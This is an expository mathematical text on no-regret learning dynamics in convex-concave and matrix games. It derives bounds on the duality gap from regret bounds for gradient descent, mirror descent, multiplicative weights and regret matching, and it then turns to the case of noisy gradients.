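# No-regret learning in convex-concave games: from regret bounds to equilibrium under noisy gradients

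## The game, the learners and the measure of success

No-regret learning is a family of methods for making repeated decisions without a forecast of what comes next. A learner repeatedly picks a point and then observes its loss, and in the long run it does about as well on average as the best single choice in hindsight. When two such learners play a zero-sum game, where one player's loss is the other's gain, their average choices approach an equilibrium. No-regret learning can therefore be used to compute equilibria and to solve optimisation problems that can be written as games. *No-Regret Dynamics in the Fenchel Game* (Wang, Abernethy and Levy, 2021) shows that several classical algorithms for minimising a convex function, including gradient descent with averaging and Nesterov's accelerated methods, amount to two players running suitable strategies in such a game.

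### Convex-concave games and their equilibria

One player, the minimiser, chooses a point x from a set X to make the number f(x,y) small, while the other, the maximiser, chooses y from a set Y to make it large. Both sets are convex, meaning that each contains the line segment between any two of its points. The game is convex-concave if f is convex in x for every fixed y (its graph never rises above its chords) and concave in y for every fixed x (its graph never dips below them). Linear functions are both convex and concave, so the game is convex-concave whenever f is linear in each argument separately.

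An equilibrium, or saddle point, is a pair (x⋆, y⋆) from which neither player can gain by changing alone:

f(x⋆, y) ≤ f(x⋆, y⋆) ≤ f(x, y⋆) for every x in X and every y in Y.

The left inequality rules out a gain for the maximiser, the right one a gain for the minimiser.

Matrix games are the oldest instance. In the set-up of Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, the minimiser picks a row of a matrix M, the maximiser picks a column at the same time, and the entry where they meet is the minimiser's loss. Rows and columns are not convex sets, but probability distributions over them are. A player who draws a row or column at random from such a distribution uses a mixed strategy, and if x and y are the two distributions, the expected loss is xᵀMy, which is linear in each. Matching pennies is a small example. Each player shows one face of a coin, and the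 minimiser wins if the faces agree:

| Minimiser's loss | Maximiser shows heads | Maximiser shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Minimiser shows heads | −1 | 1 |
| Minimiser shows tails | 1 | −1 |

At the equilibrium, each player shows heads with probability one half. No pair of fixed faces is an equilibrium, because one player could always gain by switching.

A change of variables turns this game into the simplest convex-concave game that is still interesting. Let the minimiser show heads with probability p and the maximiser with probability q. The expected loss works out to −(2p − 1)(2q − 1). Now write x = 2p − 1 for the minimiser's tilt towards heads and y = 1 − 2q for the maximiser's tilt towards tails, and the loss becomes

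f(x,y) = xy, with x and y both in [−1, 1].

The point (0,0) is an equilibrium because f(0,y) = f(x,0) = 0 for all x and y, so neither player can change the payoff alone. No other point is an equilibrium. If x is positive, the maximiser's best response is y = 1, but the minimiser's best response to y = 1 is x = −1. The same argument with the signs reversed rules out negative x. If x is zero and y is not, the minimiser can lower the payoff by moving x away from zero.

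### When an equilibrium exists

Suppose the players had to move in turn. If the minimiser commits first, the best loss it can secure is the minimum over x of max over v of f(x,v). If the maximiser commits first, the minimiser's loss is the maximum over y of min over u of f(u,y). Moving second never hurts, so the first number is at least as large as the second. By the minimax theorem the two coincide,

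min over x of max over y of f(x,y) = max over y of min over x of f(x,y),

whenever X and Y are convex and compact (in finite dimensions: closed and bounded) and f is continuous and convex-concave. The common number is the value of the game. Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, proves a version that also assumes bounded slopes, and shows how the theorem yields an equilibrium: a saddle point exists exactly when the two numbers agree and some x and some y attain the outer minimum and the outer maximum. Compactness takes care of the second condition.

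The curvature assumption matters because a saddle point may not exist without it. Orabona gives the example f(x,y) = (x − y)² on [−1, 1] × [−1, 1], where the minimiser wants to be near the maximiser and the maximiser wants to be far away. This f is convex in x, but it is also convex in y rather than concave. If the minimiser commits to x first, the maximiser chooses the farther endpoint and the loss is (1 + |x|)², which is smallest at x = 0, where it equals 1. If the maximiser commits first, the minimiser chooses x = y and the loss is 0. These values differ, so there is no saddle point. The same conclusion follows directly from the players' incentives, since the minimiser can lower the loss by moving to y whenever x ≠ y, and the maximiser can raise it by moving away whenever x = y.

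An equilibrium can also fail to exist when the sets leave out a boundary point. For f(x,y) = xy with both players restricted to (0, 1], the value is 0 whichever player moves first, but there is no equilibrium because the minimiser can always lower f by choosing a smaller positive x.

### The duality gap

An algorithm stops after finitely many rounds and lands near an equilibrium at best, so one needs a number for how near. The duality gap of a pair (x,y) is

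gap(x,y) = max over v in Y of f(x,v) − min over u in X of f(u,y).

Adding and subtracting f(x,y) splits the duality gap into two terms. The first, max over v of f(x,v) − f(x,y), is the most the maximiser could gain by deviating, and the second, f(x,y) − min over u of f(u,y), is the most the minimiser could gain. Neither term can be negative, because each player can always keep its current strategy. The gap is therefore zero exactly when both terms are zero, which is the definition of an equilibrium.

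In the running example, the best reply to x gives the maximiser a payoff of |x|, and the best reply to y gives the minimiser a loss of −|y|, so the gap is |x| + |y|. At (1/2, −1/4) the gap is 3/4. The payoff is −1/8; the maximiser could raise it to 1/2, a gain of 5/8, and the minimiser could lower it to −1/4, a gain of 1/8. At (1, 0) the payoff equals the value of the game, 0, but the gap is 1, so a payoff close to the value does not show that the players are close to equilibrium.

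Orabona points out that the distance to the equilibrium, which may seem a natural alternative to the gap, can shrink arbitrarily slowly. If f is nearly flat around its minimum, a point can be almost optimal and still far from the optimum, so convexity alone gives no rate for the distance. The gap also has the practical advantage that it can be computed by solving two one-player optimisation problems, without knowing where the equilibrium is.

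Papers often state their results in terms of an ε-equilibrium instead of the gap, and converting between the two can introduce a factor of two. A gap of at most ε guarantees an ε-equilibrium, in which neither player can gain more than ε by deviating, but an ε-equilibrium can have a gap as large as 2ε. Wang and colleagues use another convention, under which each player's worst-case payoff must lie within ε of the value. At (1/2, −1/4), the worst-case payoffs fall short of the value by 1/2 and 1/4, while the gains from deviating are 5/8 and 1/8. Both pairs sum to the gap, 3/4.

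### Regret and comparators

Take the minimiser's side and forget for a moment that the opponent is also learning. In round t the player commits to xₜ, and only then learns the loss function, here f(·, yₜ). Hazan (2019), in *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization*, allows an adversary to pick the losses, even in response to the player's own decision, provided that they are bounded and convex. No statistical model of the opponent could survive that, so the yardstick has to be relative. The player's regret against a fixed choice u, the comparator, is

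R_X(u) = Σ f(xₜ, yₜ) − Σ f(u, yₜ), summed over rounds t = 1, …, T.

The maximiser's regret against a comparator v in Y is, with the signs turned round,

R_Y(v) = Σ f(xₜ, v) − Σ f(xₜ, yₜ).

In the running example, let the maximiser play 1, 1, −1, 1 while the minimiser plays 0 four times. The minimiser's total loss is 0, and playing a fixed u would have given a loss of 2u, so R_X(u) = −2u. The regret is 2 against u = −1, the best fixed choice in hindsight, and −2 against u = 1, the worst. Hazan defines regret against the best comparator, while Orabona keeps u as an argument, which is more convenient when it matters who chose u and when.

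An algorithm is no-regret if its regret grows more slowly than T whatever the opponent does, so that R_X(u)/T has a limit of at most zero. A typical bound grows like √T, so after 10,000 rounds the total regret is at most of order 100 and the average at most of order 0.01. For matrix games with n rows and losses between 0 and 1, Freund and Schapire bound the average regret of their algorithm by √(2 ln n / T) + (ln n)/T, which is about 0.015 when n = 3 and T = 10,000.

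Playing an equilibrium strategy in every round is not a no-regret algorithm. If the maximiser always plays y = 1 and the minimiser always plays x = 0, the minimiser's regret against u = −1 after T rounds is T. Equilibrium play is safe, but it does not exploit an opponent's mistakes. Freund and Schapire gave this as one reason to learn during play instead of computing a strategy beforehand. Their other reasons were that the matrix may be unknown or too large for linear programming.

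### One round of play

Now let both players learn. In round t the minimiser chooses xₜ and the maximiser chooses yₜ, neither seeing the other's move. Each then receives a gradient, the slope of the payoff in its own variable at (xₜ, yₜ). The minimiser's gradient gₜ gives the direction in which f rises fastest as x changes, so it steps the other way; the maximiser steps along its gradient hₜ. With a step size η > 0 and a projection that returns any point outside the set to the nearest point inside, the updates are

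xₜ₊₁ = project(xₜ − η gₜ), yₜ₊₁ = project(yₜ + η hₜ).

This is projected gradient descent for one player and ascent for the other. Other update rules fit the same protocol.

A gradient is enough to control regret because a convex function lies above its tangents. For every comparator u,

f(xₜ, yₜ) − f(u, yₜ) ≤ ⟨gₜ, xₜ − u⟩,

where the brackets denote the inner product. An algorithm that keeps the sum of the right-hand sides small therefore keeps its regret small. Where f has a kink and no gradient, a subgradient, meaning the slope of any line or plane that touches the graph from below, does the same job.

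For f(x,y) = xy, the minimiser's gradient is yₜ and the maximiser's is xₜ. Starting from (0.5, 0.5) with η = 0.1, one round leads to (0.45, 0.55). The gap is 1 both before and after the round. Current play can circle an equilibrium without getting closer to it, so the standard guarantees concern average play, the pair (x̄, ȳ) with x̄ = (1/T) Σ xₜ and ȳ = (1/T) Σ yₜ.

### Noisy gradients and fair bets

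Players often cannot compute exact gradients. The payoff may be an expectation, which is an integral over a random quantity, and Nemirovski, Juditsky and colleagues (2009), in *Robust Stochastic Approximation Approach to Stochastic Programming*, note that one cannot compute such an integral accurately in more than about five dimensions. They instead assume a source of random vectors whose expectation is a correct subgradient. The player then sees a noisy gradient gₜ + εₜ, where the error εₜ has expectation zero given everything that happened before.

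In the running example, the minimiser should receive yₜ. Suppose it instead receives yₜ + 1 or yₜ − 1, each with probability 1/2. If yₜ = 0.2, it receives 1.2 or −0.8. Half the time the sign is wrong and the step goes in the wrong direction, but the average is still 0.2.

A betting example shows why such errors need not make the regret large. A gambler stakes bₜ on toss t of a fair coin and wins bₜεₜ, where εₜ is 1 on heads and −1 on tails. The stake may depend on all the earlier tosses. Given those tosses, bₜ is a known number and εₜ still averages to zero, so the expected winnings of round t are zero under any staking rule. A random term whose expected value is zero given the past is called a martingale difference. These terms need not be independent. If the gambler doubles the stake after every loss, for example, the size of the winnings depends heavily on the earlier tosses.

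The total also stays small compared with T. Its variance is the expected value of (Σ bₜεₜ)². Each cross term bₛεₛbₜεₜ with s < t averages to zero, because everything in it except εₜ is known before toss t, so the variance equals the sum of the expected squared stakes. If no stake exceeds 1 in size, the standard deviation of the total is at most √T. For 10,000 rounds, this bound is 100 in total, or 0.01 per round.

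In the game, xₜ − u takes the place of the stake. Replacing gₜ with gₜ + εₜ changes the sum that the algorithm controls by Σ ⟨εₜ, xₜ − u⟩. If the comparator u is fixed before play, each term is a martingale difference because the player computes xₜ from earlier gradients only. Nemirovski and colleagues base their analysis on this step, which requires xₜ to be chosen before εₜ is revealed. A gambler who could set the stake after seeing the coin would choose bₜ = εₜ and win 1 in every round.

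### Origins

John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem for matrix games in 1928, and Maurice Sion extended it to a much wider class of payoffs in 1958. By Orabona's account, Leonard Savage proposed the idea of regret in 1951 while reviewing Abraham Wald's work on statistical decisions, John Milnor seems to have suggested the word, which Savage disliked, and in 1957 James Hannan gave a randomised algorithm for repeated games whose expected average regret vanishes. In optimisation, *Cesari convergence of the gradient method of approximating saddle points* (Nemirovski and Yudin, 1978) studied the gradient method for convex-concave functions through its running averages, an approach usually called Cesàro convergence. Nemirovski and colleagues credit the pair with combining long steps and averaging, which gives an error of order 1/√t after t steps. In 1996 Freund and Schapire applied multiplicative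 weights to matrix games. The learner keeps a weight on every row, shrinks each weight by a factor that depends on the loss the row would have suffered, and plays rows with probability proportional to their weights. Their regret bound gave a short new proof of von Neumann's theorem and a way to solve games approximately.

With exact gradients, the sum of the two players' average regrets bounds the duality gap of their average play. Noise perturbs this sum and makes any guarantee probabilistic. Given a regret bound for each player and only noisy gradients, how close is average play to equilibrium after T rounds, and with what probability?

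## From two regret bounds to an approximate equilibrium

We first assume that both players receive exact gradients. A guarantee for average play then follows from two separate results: an inequality that converts any two regret bounds into a bound on the duality gap, and a regret bound for each player's learning algorithm.

### The regret-to-gap inequality

Whatever the players did in rounds 1 to T, their average play satisfies

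gap(x̄, ȳ) ≤ [max over u of R_X(u) + max over v of R_Y(v)] / T.

To prove it, fix one comparator u in X and one comparator v in Y, and leave the maxima until the end.

1. Since f is convex in its first argument, its value at an average is at most the average of its values (Jensen's inequality): f(x̄, v) ≤ (1/T) Σ f(xₜ, v).
2. Since f is concave in its second argument, the reverse holds there: f(u, ȳ) ≥ (1/T) Σ f(u, yₜ).
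3. Subtracting gives f(x̄, v) − f(u, ȳ) ≤ (1/T) Σ [f(xₜ, v) − f(u, yₜ)].
4. Adding and subtracting f(xₜ, yₜ) inside the sum turns the right-hand side into (1/T) Σ [f(xₜ, v) − f(xₜ, yₜ)] + (1/T) Σ [f(xₜ, yₜ) − f(u, yₜ)], which is [R_Y(v) + R_X(u)] / T.
5. So f(x̄, v) − f(u, ȳ) ≤ [R_X(u) + R_Y(v)] / T for every u and v. Now choose v to maximise f(x̄, v) and u to minimise f(u, ȳ). The left-hand side becomes the duality gap, and the right-hand side is at most the sum of the two largest regrets divided by T.

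Step 4 uses the zero-sum assumption. The payoff f(xₜ, yₜ) counts as a loss in one regret and as a gain in the other, so it drops out of the sum. If the two players had unrelated payoffs, two different totals would remain.

Game theorists call results of this kind folk theorems because, according to Orabona, they were widely known in the 1950s but unpublished. Grand-Clément and Kroer (2021), in *Conic Blackwell Algorithm*, state the inequality for regrets computed from gradients alone, Σ ⟨gₜ, xₜ − u⟩ for the minimiser. These linearised regrets are at least as large as the true ones, so any upper bound on them also bounds the true regrets.

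If f is linear in each argument, steps 1 and 2 are equalities, and the gap equals the sum of the two players' largest regrets divided by T. In the earlier four-round example, the maximiser plays 1, 1, −1, 1 and the minimiser always plays 0. The minimiser's largest regret is 2 and the maximiser's is 0, so the gap is 2/4 = 1/2. Computing the gap |x| + |y| directly at the average play (0, 1/2) also gives 1/2.

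### What the inequality asks of the players

The bound on the gap depends only on the sum of the two regrets, so one player may do badly if the other does well enough. The sum of the players' largest regrets is never negative, because the gap is never negative. A proof can let the maximiser see xₜ before moving and play a best response to it. The maximiser's regret is then at most zero, so the minimiser's regret alone bounds the gap. As Orabona notes, this requires stronger access to the game, because the maximiser must solve an optimisation problem exactly in every round, and a gradient is not enough for that.

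The comparators that matter are the ones chosen in step 5. The minimiser's comparator is a best response to the maximiser's average play ȳ, and the maximiser's is a best response to x̄, so neither is known until the last round is over. In the running example, R_X(u) = Σ xₜyₜ − uTȳ, so the relevant u is −1 if ȳ is positive and 1 if ȳ is negative. When ȳ is close to zero, the last few rounds can switch u between −1 and 1. This is not a problem with exact gradients, because the regret bounds below hold for every u on the same run, but it will be the central difficulty when the gradients are noisy.

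The cancellation in step 4 also requires both regrets to refer to the same pairs of moves. Many game-solving programs break this rule by alternation: the minimiser updates first, and the maximiser then learns from the new point xₜ₊₁ instead of xₜ. Orabona gives the corrected inequality, in which x̄ averages the updated points and the right-hand side gains the term

(1/T) Σ [f(xₜ₊₁, yₜ) − f(xₜ, yₜ)].

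For gradient descent on a payoff that is linear in x, this term is never positive, because each update lowers the loss the minimiser has just seen. In the running example, each round in which the projection is inactive adds −ηyₜ² to the term. For other learners the term can be positive, and Orabona cites a counterexample by Farina and colleagues in which average play under alternation fails to solve the game.

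The inequality also proves the minimax theorem for compact sets and bounded slopes. The gap of any pair is at least min over x of max over y of f, minus max over y of min over x of f. If both players run no-regret learners, the gap of their average play tends to zero, so the min-max is at most the max-min. The min-max is also always at least the max-min, so the two are equal.

### The regret of gradient descent

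Projected gradient descent needs only two constants: D, the largest distance between two points of the decision set, and G, an upper bound on the length of the gradients. Projection onto a convex set never increases the distance to a point inside it. Hence, for every u in X,

‖xₜ₊₁ − u‖² ≤ ‖xₜ − ηgₜ − u‖² = ‖xₜ − u‖² − 2η⟨gₜ, xₜ − u⟩ + η²‖gₜ‖².

Solving for the inner product gives

⟨gₜ, xₜ − u⟩ ≤ [‖xₜ − u‖² − ‖xₜ₊₁ − u‖²] / (2η) + (η/2)‖gₜ‖².

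Summed over all rounds, the squared distances cancel in pairs and leave only the first and the last. The last has a minus sign, so dropping it keeps the inequality valid:

R_X(u) ≤ ‖x₁ − u‖²/(2η) + (η/2) Σ ‖gₜ‖² ≤ D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2.

The first term is large when the steps are small, because the player then takes long to get from its starting point to u. The second grows with the step size. Orabona traces it to the order of play: the player commits to xₜ before it sees the loss. The two terms balance at η = D/(G√T), where

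R_X(u) ≤ DG√T for every u in X.

No algorithm can improve the 1/√T rate by more than a constant factor against arbitrary losses, but two suitable learners playing each other in a smooth game can beat it. *Exact-Form Regret for Gradient Descent, Mirror Descent and Follow-the-Regularized-Leader* (Soleymani, Farina and Jaillet, 2026) shows that gradient descent also has regret of order √T against certain rules that replace each xₜ by a point depending on xₜ. Bounding the duality gap requires only regret against fixed comparators.

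In the running example, each player's interval has length D = 2, and the gradients yₜ and xₜ have size at most G = 1. Each regret is therefore at most 2√T, and the gap of average play is at most 4/√T. With step size η = 2/40 = 0.05, the gap is at most 0.1 after 1,600 rounds. The bound is tighter if we use the actual starting point, x₁ = y₁ = 0.5. Each player's comparator is then at most 1.5 away, so retuning the step size gives a bound of 3/√T, and 900 rounds suffice.

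The averages can also be computed exactly as long as play stays inside the square. The update xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − ηyₜ gives Σ yₜ = (x₁ − x_{T+1})/η, and the maximiser's update gives Σ xₜ = (y_{T+1} − y₁)/η. Hence

x̄ = (y_{T+1} − y₁)/(ηT) and ȳ = (x₁ − x_{T+1})/(ηT).

The numerators are at most 2 in absolute value, so the averages shrink however current play moves. Starting from (0.5, 0.5) with η = 0.05, current play spirals outwards to about (0.73, 0.63) after 250 rounds, and its gap rises from 1 to 1.36. The average over those rounds is about (0.010, −0.019), with a gap of 0.03. For the same start and step size, the regret bound guarantees only that this gap is at most 0.23. The bound is looser because it has to hold against any opponent, whereas here the errors largely cancel as play circles the equilibrium.

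### Mirror descent and multiplicative weights

Gradient descent measures distance in the Euclidean way, which suits a ball or a box but not necessarily a set of probability distributions. Mirror descent keeps the structure of the proof and changes the distance. It starts from a function ω on the decision set that is strongly convex with respect to some norm, meaning that ω exceeds each of its tangents by at least half the squared distance in that norm. The excess itself serves as the new distance:

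V(x, u) = ω(u) − ω(x) − ⟨∇ω(x), u − x⟩.

This quantity is the Bregman divergence. The update chooses xₜ₊₁ to minimise η⟨gₜ, x⟩ + V(xₜ, x), which balances moving against the gradient with staying close to xₜ. With ω(x) = ½‖x‖², the divergence is half the squared Euclidean distance, and the update is projected gradient descent.

Because xₜ₊₁ is a minimiser, moving from it towards any u cannot lower the objective at first, which gives

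η⟨gₜ, xₜ₊₁ − u⟩ ≤ V(xₜ, u) − V(xₜ₊₁, u) − V(xₜ, xₜ₊₁).

The regret involves xₜ and not xₜ₊₁, so one adds η⟨gₜ, xₜ − xₜ₊₁⟩ to both sides. This extra term is at most η‖gₜ‖∗‖xₜ − xₜ₊₁‖, where ‖·‖∗ is the dual norm, the matching way to measure gradients. Strong convexity makes V(xₜ, xₜ₊₁) at least ½‖xₜ − xₜ₊₁‖². Since ab − b²/2 is never more than a²/2, the result is the step inequality that Nemirovski and colleagues use throughout:

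η⟨gₜ, xₜ − u⟩ ≤ V(xₜ, u) − V(xₜ₊₁, u) + (η²/2)‖gₜ‖∗².

The divergences cancel in pairs as before, so R_X(u) ≤ V(x₁, u)/η + (η/2) Σ ‖gₜ‖∗².

Let the decision set be the simplex, the set of probability distributions over n actions, and let ω(x) = Σ xᵢ ln xᵢ, the negative entropy. The matching norm is the sum of absolute values, and its dual is the largest absolute entry. The update has a closed form, known as multiplicative weights, which multiplies each probability xₜ,ᵢ by exp(−ηgₜ,ᵢ) and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If x₁ is the uniform distribution, then V(x₁, u) = Σ uᵢ ln(nuᵢ), which is at most ln n.

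If the losses lie in [0, 1], subtract 1/2 from all of them. This changes neither the update, where the rescaling removes it, nor the regret, since the player and the comparator both save exactly 1/2 per round. All entries are now at most 1/2 in size, so the regret is at most (ln n)/η + ηT/8. The best step size, η = √(8 ln n / T), gives

R_X(u) ≤ √(T ln n / 2) for every u.

The leading term is half of the one in Freund and Schapire's 1996 bound.

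If both players run this algorithm in a matrix game with 100 actions per player and entries in [0, 1], the gap of average play is at most 2√(ln 100 / (2T)) = √(2 ln 100 / T). Bringing this bound down to 0.05 requires T = 2 × 4.605 / 0.0025, about 3,700 rounds, with η close to 0.1. The bound depends on the number of actions only through its logarithm, so a game with 10,000 actions per player needs only twice as many rounds.

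### Which geometry wins

For the same 100-action game, gradient descent has a much weaker guarantee. After 1/2 is subtracted, a gradient has 100 entries of size up to 1/2, so its Euclidean length can reach 5. The corners of the simplex are the points farthest from the uniform distribution, at a distance just under 1. The regret bound is therefore about 5√T per player, and guaranteeing a gap of 0.05 takes 39,600 rounds, more than ten times as many as with multiplicative weights.

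This comparison depends on gradients with many large entries. In a game of hide-and-seek with 100 boxes, by contrast, the minimiser loses 1 if both players pick the same box and 0 otherwise. The minimiser's gradient is the maximiser's probability vector, whose Euclidean length never exceeds 1. Gradient descent then has a regret bound of about √T per player and needs fewer than 1,600 rounds. The general multiplicative-weights bound still requires about 3,700, because it uses only the gradient's largest entry.

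Nemirovski and colleagues calculate how large such differences can be. On the simplex, ignoring constants, the Euclidean bound divided by the entropy bound lies between 1/√(ln n) and √(n / ln n), and both extremes occur. For n = 100 the extremes are 0.47 and 4.7, and squaring them gives the ratio of rounds needed for the same accuracy. Multiplicative weights can therefore gain much more than they can lose, which is why the paper recommends entropy for large simplices. They also take slightly less computation, with a number of operations proportional to n per round, against n ln n for the Euclidean projection. On a Euclidean ball the Euclidean method has the advantage, because the ball is far wider in the sum-of-absolute-values norm than in the Euclidean norm.

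The two players can use different geometries, since the regret-to-gap inequality only adds their regret bounds. For example, Nemirovski and colleagues consider the problem of minimising the largest of m convex functions. The minimiser chooses a point in the problem's feasible set, while the maximiser chooses a probability distribution over the m functions and can use entropy, which contributes a factor of order √(ln m) to its regret bound.

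### Learners without a step size

The formulas for η require G, the bound on the gradients, and a safe value can be far too large. Grand-Clément and Kroer note that in practice G may be hard to obtain, and that on a very large game a bad step size may become apparent only late in the run. Adaptive variants of mirror descent use the gradients seen so far instead of G. For gradient descent, a step size at round t proportional to D/√(Σ ‖gₛ‖²), with the sum over rounds s ≤ t, gives a regret of order D√(Σ ‖gₜ‖²) without knowledge of G or T. AdaHedge adapts its step size in a similar way on the simplex.

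Regret matching has no step size to adapt. For each action, it keeps a running total of how much lower the player's loss would have been from always choosing that action, and it plays actions in proportion to the positive totals. If the totals are 3, 1 and −2, it plays the three actions with probabilities 3/4, 1/4 and 0. If no total is positive, it can use any distribution.

Its regret bound has a short proof. The vector ρₜ of savings in round t has entries ⟨gₜ, xₜ⟩ − gₜ,ᵢ. The average saving under the player's distribution xₜ is zero, and xₜ is proportional to the vector of positive totals, so ρₜ is orthogonal to that vector. By Pythagoras, the vector's squared length grows by at most ‖ρₜ‖² per round. With losses in [0, 1] this is at most n, so after T rounds no total exceeds √(nT).

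This guarantee is much weaker than that of multiplicative weights. For 100 actions and a gap of 0.05, it requires 160,000 rounds. Practitioners have nonetheless favoured regret matching. The poker programs that beat professional players used counterfactual regret minimisation, which splits a sequential game into one small regret problem per decision point. According to Grand-Clément and Kroer, the best versions solve each of these problems with regret matching+, a variant that resets negative totals to zero after every round. The reset lets an action that did badly early on return quickly once it becomes useful, and it leaves the worst-case bound unchanged.

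Regret matching works only on simplices. Grand-Clément and Kroer's CBA+ extends the idea to other sets, including norm balls and certain confidence regions, and keeps the √T regret. In their experiments on distributionally robust learning, where the maximiser chooses the weights on the training data, CBA+ did better by orders of magnitude than mirror descent with the step sizes that theory prescribes. It still did better, with a few near-ties, when they multiplied those fixed steps by factors of up to 10,000. A regret bound thus gives a run length that is certain to be sufficient, but it is a poor guide to which learner will be fastest on a given game.

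### Constant or decreasing steps

A moderate error in a constant step size increases the bound for gradient descent only slightly. If the step is θ times the best one, the bound grows by a factor of (θ + 1/θ)/2. Doubling or halving the step adds 25 per cent, while an error by a factor of ten makes the bound about five times as large.

In the running example with η = 0.05, the bound on the gap after T rounds is 80/T + 0.05, so running longer than planned cannot bring it below 0.05. The bound is 0.1 at the planned 1,600 rounds and 0.055 after 16,000. If η had been chosen for 16,000 rounds, the bound would have been about 0.03.

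When T is unknown, the steps can shrink as play goes on. Dividing the step inequality by a changing ηₜ spoils the cancellation of distances and leaves terms of the form (1/ηₜ₊₁ − 1/ηₜ)‖xₜ₊₁ − u‖²/2. On a bounded set each squared distance is at most D², and the remaining factors then cancel in pairs, so that

R_X(u) ≤ D²/(2η_T) + (G²/2) Σ ηₜ.

Since Σ 1/√t is at most 2√T, the steps ηₜ = D/(G√(2t)) give a regret of at most √2·DG√T for every T. Not knowing T therefore increases the bound by a factor of √2, so guaranteeing the same gap takes twice as many rounds. Orabona warns that the set must be bounded, because gradient descent with steps that change over time can fail on unbounded sets.

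Multiplicative weights has the same problem even though the simplex is bounded, because the divergence V(xₜ, u) contains ln(1/xₜ,ᵢ), which grows without bound as the probability xₜ,ᵢ approaches zero. Computing the weights afresh in each round from the total losses so far and the current step size, instead of updating the previous weights, avoids this problem. With ηₜ = 2√(ln n / t), the regret is at most √(T ln n), again a factor of √2 above the bound for known T.

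A cruder method works for any learner with a √T bound. The player restarts the learner in blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8, ... rounds, using the step size for each block's length. The block regrets add up to at most 3.5 times the bound for a known T.

### Which rounds to average

Average play can weight rounds unequally. With positive weights wₜ that sum to W, define x̄ and ȳ as weighted averages and multiply each round's regret by wₜ. The proof of the regret-to-gap inequality still works with W in place of T if both players use the same weights; otherwise the payoffs f(xₜ, yₜ) no longer cancel. Wang and colleagues build their framework on this weighted version, and choosing wₜ = t lets them recover Nesterov's accelerated methods.

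The weighted version needs a bound on the weighted regret, which does not follow from a bound on the ordinary regret. Suppose that in the running example the maximiser plays 1 in the first half of the rounds and −1 in the second, while the minimiser always plays −1. The minimiser's total loss is zero, and so is the total loss of every fixed u, so the minimiser's ordinary regret is zero. With weights wₜ = t, the second half counts about three times as much as the first. The weighted average of yₜ is about −1/2, and the weighted regret against u = 1 is about 1 per round.

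For gradient descent, multiplying the step inequality by wₜ before summing gives a weighted regret bound. The table lists the guarantees for several combinations of step sizes and weights. Each guarantee is the listed factor times DG/√T, and the last column applies the factor to both players of the running example.

| Steps | Average over | Factor | Rounds for a gap of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| constant | all rounds, equal weights | 1 | 1,600 |
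| constant, same step size | second half, equal weights | 1.5 | 3,600 |
| constant, retuned | all rounds, weights t | 1.41 | 3,200 |
| decreasing as 1/√t | all rounds, equal weights | 1.41 | 3,200 |
| decreasing as 1/√t | second half, weights 1/√t | 1.71 | 4,700 |

The second row applies the regret bound to the last T/2 rounds, treating the halfway point as the start. For the third row, increasing weights leave terms (wₜ − wₜ₋₁)‖xₜ − u‖²/(2η), which sum to at most w_T D²/(2η). For weights t^q, W is at least w_T·T/(q + 1), so dividing by W makes the first term of the bound q + 1 times as large. A larger step size limits the increase in the whole bound to a factor of √(q + 1).

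The last row is a scheme from Nemirovski and colleagues that weights each round by its step size. The step inequality then cancels without division by ηₜ. But if the average covers all rounds, the sum of the squared step sizes grows like ln T, and the bound gains a logarithmic factor. Leaving out the first half of the rounds removes this factor. When the two players have different values of D and G, their step sizes can differ by a constant factor but must shrink at the same rate, or their weights will not match.

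By these bounds, equal weights over all rounds are never worse than the alternatives, but in experiments increasing weights have done better, at least with exact gradients. Gao, Kroer and Goldfarb (2019), in *Increasing iterate averaging for solving saddle-point problems*, tried weights of t, t² and t³ on matrix games, sequential games, market equilibria and image denoising. Increasing weights beat equal weights by orders of magnitude in all their tests, with no extra computation, since the algorithm itself runs unchanged. They prove only that weights of t^q worsen the bound by a factor of at most q + 1, for primal-dual methods with an error of order 1/T, which does not explain the gain. A likely reason is that the effect of a bad start fades slowly under equal weights. After 1,600 rounds, the first 100 still make up 6 per cent of an equal-weight average but only 0.4 per cent of one with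 weights t.

The learning algorithm must also work with the weights. Grand-Clément and Kroer report that regret matching+ and CBA+ are compatible with weights t on the plays alone, but plain regret matching and basic CBA are not. For basic CBA, they prove a guarantee only if the same weights are also used in the running totals from which it computes its next move.

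## Why the bound must cover every comparator at once

The regret bounds for exact gradients cover the best responses to average play, even though nobody knows these in advance. With noisy gradients, both average play and the best responses to it depend on the noise. A bound that is correct for each comparator chosen in advance can then fail for these best responses, which determine the duality gap.

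### Where the comparator meets the noise

Suppose the minimiser receives gₜ + εₜ instead of gₜ. Its linearised regret against u splits into two sums:

Σ ⟨gₜ, xₜ − u⟩ = Σ ⟨gₜ + εₜ, xₜ − u⟩ + Σ ⟨εₜ, u − xₜ⟩.

The first sum on the right is the regret computed from the gradients the player saw. The regret proofs for gradient descent and mirror descent work for any sequence of vectors, including noisy gradients, so they still bound this sum for every u at once. The second sum equals ⟨S, u⟩ − Σ ⟨εₜ, xₜ⟩, where S = Σ εₜ is the total noise. Each term ⟨εₜ, xₜ⟩ has mean zero given the past and does not involve u, so the choice of u interacts with the noise only through ⟨S, u⟩.

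If u is fixed before the first round, ⟨S, u⟩ has expectation zero. But the duality gap involves the best response to ȳ, and ȳ comes from an opponent who has been reacting to the minimiser, who has been reacting to the noise. In the running example the connection is explicit. As long as play stays inside the square, the noise adds one term to the earlier formula for ȳ:

ȳ = (x₁ − x_{T+1})/(ηT) − S/T.

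When the total noise S is positive, it pulls ȳ down. The best response to a negative ȳ is u = 1, which makes the noise term uS positive. When S is negative, it pulls ȳ up, which favours u = −1, and uS is again positive. Because the comparator is chosen after the noise is drawn, it tends to take the sign that makes the noise count against the player.

### Four guarantees

A theorem about a noisy learner can place the words "for every u" inside or outside the statement about chance, and it can concern the expected regret or the regret on most runs. This gives four guarantees, here written for the minimiser with a regret bound r:

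| Guarantee | Statement | Does it bound the duality gap? |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, in expectation | for every u, E[R_X(u)] ≤ r | no |
| Pointwise, high-probability | for every u, P(R_X(u) ≤ r) ≥ 1 − δ | not in general |
| Uniform, in expectation | E[max over u of R_X(u)] ≤ r | yes, its expected value |
| Uniform, high-probability | P(R_X(u) ≤ r for every u) ≥ 1 − δ | yes, with the stated probability |

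If the maximiser has the same kind of uniform guarantee with bound s, the regret-to-gap inequality bounds the gap by (r + s)/T, either in expectation or with probability at least 1 − 2δ, depending on the kind of guarantee.

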